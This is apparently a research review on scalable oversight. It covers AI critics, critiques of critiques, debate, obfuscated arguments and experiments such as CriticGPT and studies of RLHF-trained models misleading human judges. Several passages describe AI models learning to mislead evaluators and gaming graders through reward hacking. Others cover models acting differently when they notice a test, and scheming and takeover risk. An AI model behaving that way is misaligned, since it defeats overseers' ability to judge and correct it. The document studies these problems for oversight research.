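A proof about a program shows only that the program meets its specification. Suppose the specification allows the "/safedir" function to open a file only if the file's full path starts with "/safedir". The flawed function meets this specification exactly, so Lean would accept a proof that it is correct. To rule out "/safedir2", someone has to realize that the specification must compare whole directory names. A critic could point out this gap in the specification, just as it could the bug in the code.

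In the sepsis task, a computer can count the missed cases and add up the costs, but it cannot decide how much money a hospital should spend to catch one more case. A test also cannot show whether a summary leaves out something important, a research report weighs its evidence fairly, or a change to a program is what its owner wanted. These tasks still need judgment from a person or a model. Critiques could help most with these tasks, but their mistakes are also hardest to detect here, because no test or proof can settle a disagreement between the critic and the model that wrote the answer.

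## Whether the method can be repeated, and whether it holds against misleading answers

When no test or proof can settle whether a critique is right, a developer can train another model to criticize the critique. Saunders and colleagues suggested such "critiquers of critiquers" in 2022 as future work. Labelers would judge critiques with the help of a second-level critic, just as they judge answers with the help of a critic. There is much less evidence that this works, or that critiques still help when the answers are misleading, than that critiques help people find flaws.

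### A critic for the critic

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the last n items of a list, and the model writes `return items[-n:]`. This counts n places back from the end and returns everything from there on, which works for n = 1 or n = 2. But −0 is the same as 0, so for n = 0 the function starts at the beginning and returns the whole list instead of nothing. The exchange might go like this:

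| Step | Content | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | `return items[-n:]` | not for n = 0 |
| Critique | The function crashes if n is larger than the length of the list. | no |
| Critique of the critique | There is no crash, since `[1, 2][-5:]` gives `[1, 2]`. The critique misses a real bug: `[1, 2][-0:]` gives `[1, 2]` instead of an empty list. | yes |

A labeler who saw only the critique might believe it and mark the function down for a fault it doesn't have, or disprove it and then approve the function despite its real bug. With the second-level critique, they only have to run two short expressions to see that the critique is false and that the function has a different bug.

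To train the whole chain, labelers would first rate critiques of critiques, then use the resulting model to help them rate critiques of answers, and finally use the resulting critic to help them rate answers.

The labeler judges only the last step, so the method depends on that step being easy to judge. Suppose the second-level critic instead defends the function, arguing that nobody would ask for zero items. The labeler can't settle this by running the code and has to decide what the user wanted. A third critic would face the same question.

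McAleese and colleagues called their critiques "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling. They did not know when a further step would be worthwhile, or whether critiques could work for recursive reward modeling at all. A second level of critiques makes most sense where labelers often misjudge the first. For example, when CriticGPT objected to the name of an encryption library, a second-level critic could have quoted the library's documentation.

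### People judging critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier with each level of critique. They recruited 32 university graduates, most of whom had worked as full-time data annotators, to work on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some people answered a question directly. Others read two people's answers, compared the reasoning and gave their own answer, which the researchers call a critique. For a second-level critique, a person read two answers and two critiques before answering. Unlike CriticGPT's critiques, these are new attempts at the question as well as comments on earlier attempts.

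One second-level critique builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much work in total as five separate answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took similar effort:

| Exam | One answer | One critique | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | One second-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
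| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Second-level critiques were 12 to 24 percentage points more accurate than single answers, but only 0 to 4 points more accurate than a vote among critiques. Each exam had 64 questions, so a 4-point lead is two or three questions. Most of the improvement seems to come from having several people work on the same question.

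On two exams the researchers added a third level. Accuracy rose to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best equal-effort votes, again a difference of two or three questions. There is somewhat better evidence that the work got easier than that accuracy improved. People usually became faster and more confident at higher levels. On the Chinese exam, an answer took 18 minutes on average and a second-level critique took 10.

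For oversight, it matters more what happens when AI models write everything except the final judgment. The researchers tested this with two versions of the model Qwen2.5, on exams where the models did better than the participants:

| Exam and model size | Person alone | With the model's answers | With its critiques as well | With its second-level critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
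| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| **Average** | **39.1%** | **62.1%** | **64.5%** | **64.1%** |

Seeing the model's answers helped people greatly. The model's critiques added about two points on average, and its second-level critiques added nothing. In three of the four cases, accuracy fell at the last level.

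Wen, Lou and colleagues are more optimistic. They emphasize that people usually did better (in 10 of 12 comparisons) than the model itself had done one level below. This result is useful because it means people were not just copying the model. But repeating the method requires both that people add something at each level and that another level be worth the extra work. The main comparison for this experiment also lacks an equal-effort vote. When the researchers left people out and had models judge one another's critiques, the higher levels mostly did no better than the original answers.

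### One critique or a longer exchange

McAleese and colleagues suspected that a single critique might be much weaker than a multi-step procedure such as debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), with models in every role. One model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for its solution. A critic reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the full version, the first model and the critic also reply to each other before the verdict. The researchers compared this with a setup in which the first model argues for its solution without a critic.

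They measured the judge's accuracy with an F1 score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model that solves and critiques | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programs | +14.0 |
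| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programs | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programs | −0.2 |

The changes for the last two pairs could be due to chance. In the other three, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

Leaving out the replies made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit. This is discouraging for adding levels of critique, since a reply lets the answering model criticize the critique. But the experiment covers only judging. Elasky and colleagues did not train any critics with replies to their critiques, which might teach them to make fewer false claims.

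The researchers explain the two failures by proposing that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its objections. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked the solution far less often once a critic had joined, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. They also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, in which several kinds of oversight all succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

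### Flaws that neither side can locate

A critic can know that an answer is wrong without being able to find the error. Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe this problem in *Debate update*, in which people debated physics questions in front of a judge. A debater with the wrong answer could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was false.

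Their simplest illustration is about RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater shows that the number has smaller prime factors by applying a standard test, along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues as follows:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.
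3. So it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two steps must be false. But a debater who could always tell which one could factor the number, which was chosen to make factoring infeasible. So the honest debater can only answer that there is an error somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof, which leaves the judge with two long arguments and only a vague objection to each.

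Checking a few steps of a long argument does not help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding the error. If all 50 are correct, the judge has learned almost nothing, because an argument with one wrong step would pass this check 95% of the time, nearly as often as a correct one.

A judge who refused to trust long arguments would also reject some honest ones. In two of Barnes and Christiano's examples, less than half of the honest argument took about 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step. If an argument depends on 60 steps, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 55% chance. Leike's proposal to reject answers that lack evidence would also rule out some honest answers.

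The original theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the bad step in an argument. Under that assumption, debate covered a class of problems called PSPACE, which contains the polynomial hierarchy. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited power, a judge can trust the answers only for problems in the much smaller class MA, which is roughly NP with a check that may use random numbers. This weakens the support that complexity theory gave to debate. They expect the same problem to affect iterated amplification.

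*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the arguments get so long. An AI system may be able to follow a short calculation even when the version a person could judge step by step is too long for the system to write out. A second-level critic would not help in that case, because it would have to search the same long argument. Theorists have proposed prover-estimator debate to reduce this problem. Elasky and colleagues mention it but use a simpler procedure.

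### Models that learn to persuade

An answering model does not need any plan to deceive people in order to mislead them. In the 2024 study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied repeated critiques, training made answers more convincing but hardly more correct. People also made more mistakes overall in judging them:

| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | People's errors before training | People's errors after training |
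|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | model of people's ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions about stories | model of votes on ChatbotArena | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The story questions had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible participants can't account for the results.

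In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, however, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the story experiments. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not see the story at all. The answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

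Chandna and colleagues repeated the ChatbotArena version with the full stories, a newer language model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. With the shortened stories, the newer model and instructions still kept accuracy from falling as the reward rose, but the model learned very little.

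Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or the tests in either of the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They report that the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

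Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. But the story results now support only the narrower conclusion that people's judgment can get worse when neither the answering model nor the reward model has the information to tell right from wrong. Reading the figures as typical of RLHF would be a mistake. The narrower conclusion still matters for critics, because developers want to use them on tasks where the usual judges know too little.

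The natural follow-up would give critiques to people who judge such a model's answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues noted that researchers had tested few methods of helping evaluators on misleading errors, and named the work of Saunders and colleagues as an exception. In that work, critiques helped labelers find more of the flaws planted in misleading summaries. But people had written those summaries, so the experiment did not include a model that had learned to make the errors its critic overlooks.

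### A critic from the same model

Saunders and colleagues used a single model to answer and to critique so that the critic would know what the answering model knew, but this risks giving both the same blind spots. The two might also share aims. If training has taught the answering model to seek approval at the expense of usefulness, a critic made from it may do the same and leave out flaws it could report.

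There is more evidence for shared blind spots than for shared aims. In the models-only experiments by Wen, Lou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B compared pairs of answers it had written. When both answers were wrong, its critiques reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time, and its third-level critiques 1.3%. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, an AI model rated its own critique of a research paper 8 and found no faults in it, but found several in critiques by people.

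Shared blind spots also limit what repetition can achieve. Suppose that 100 programs have a flaw, that each critic on its own misses 20 of them, and that each added critic looks for flaws the others have missed:

| Flaws still missed | One critic | Two critics | Three critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the critics' errors are independent | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| If all critics miss the same 10 flaws | 20 | 11 | 10 |

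In the second row, no number of critics gets below 10.

One response is to use a different model as the critic. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques by a weaker model improved a stronger model's answers on tests of reasoning and alignment. The weaker model only has to suggest a useful correction, which is easier than solving or judging the whole task. But the benefit depended heavily on the quality of the critiques, so the researchers filtered out poor ones before training on the rest. A weaker critic also can't report information that only the stronger model has. And models from different companies may still miss some of the same errors, because they are trained on much of the same text.

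Developers can also reward the critic for every flaw that a person confirms, which gives even a copy of the answering model an incentive to expose errors in the answer. But the critic may then learn to report only what people accept. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' unsuccessful pairs, which accepted the critic's claims without checking them, would assign such rewards poorly.

Researchers can use planted errors to measure a critic without relying on anyone's opinion of its comments. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a test in which models judge research by comparing two designs for a machine-learning experiment that differ only by one planted flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended on which design came first. They also favored specific details and conventional methods even when these contained the flaw. Real research is harder to judge, because a proposal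 may have several weaknesses and comes without a sound version for comparison.

A critic that passes such a test may still miss errors that a model has picked up in training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found a similar gap with another kind of detector, one that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The detector had been nearly perfect in earlier research on a model deliberately trained to write faulty programs, but it did little better than chance on the model that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF.

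Paul Christiano has said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A critic model might therefore report planted errors carefully in a test but be less careful in ordinary use.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano made that remark while giving the Hinton Lectures, an annual public series, in Toronto in November 2026. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he is concerned because training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading.

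Critics could make grading harder to game. Patel (2026), summarizing the interview published as *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly, to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves. This is an expert's forecast and does not rest on a test of critics.

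Leike's 2022 plan also relied on AI systems to do alignment research. But people would then have to judge that research, and some of it may not break down into easy questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a new AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Experts may disagree about this, and if they get it wrong, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment could be wrong too. Breaking up the work still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true of alignment research.
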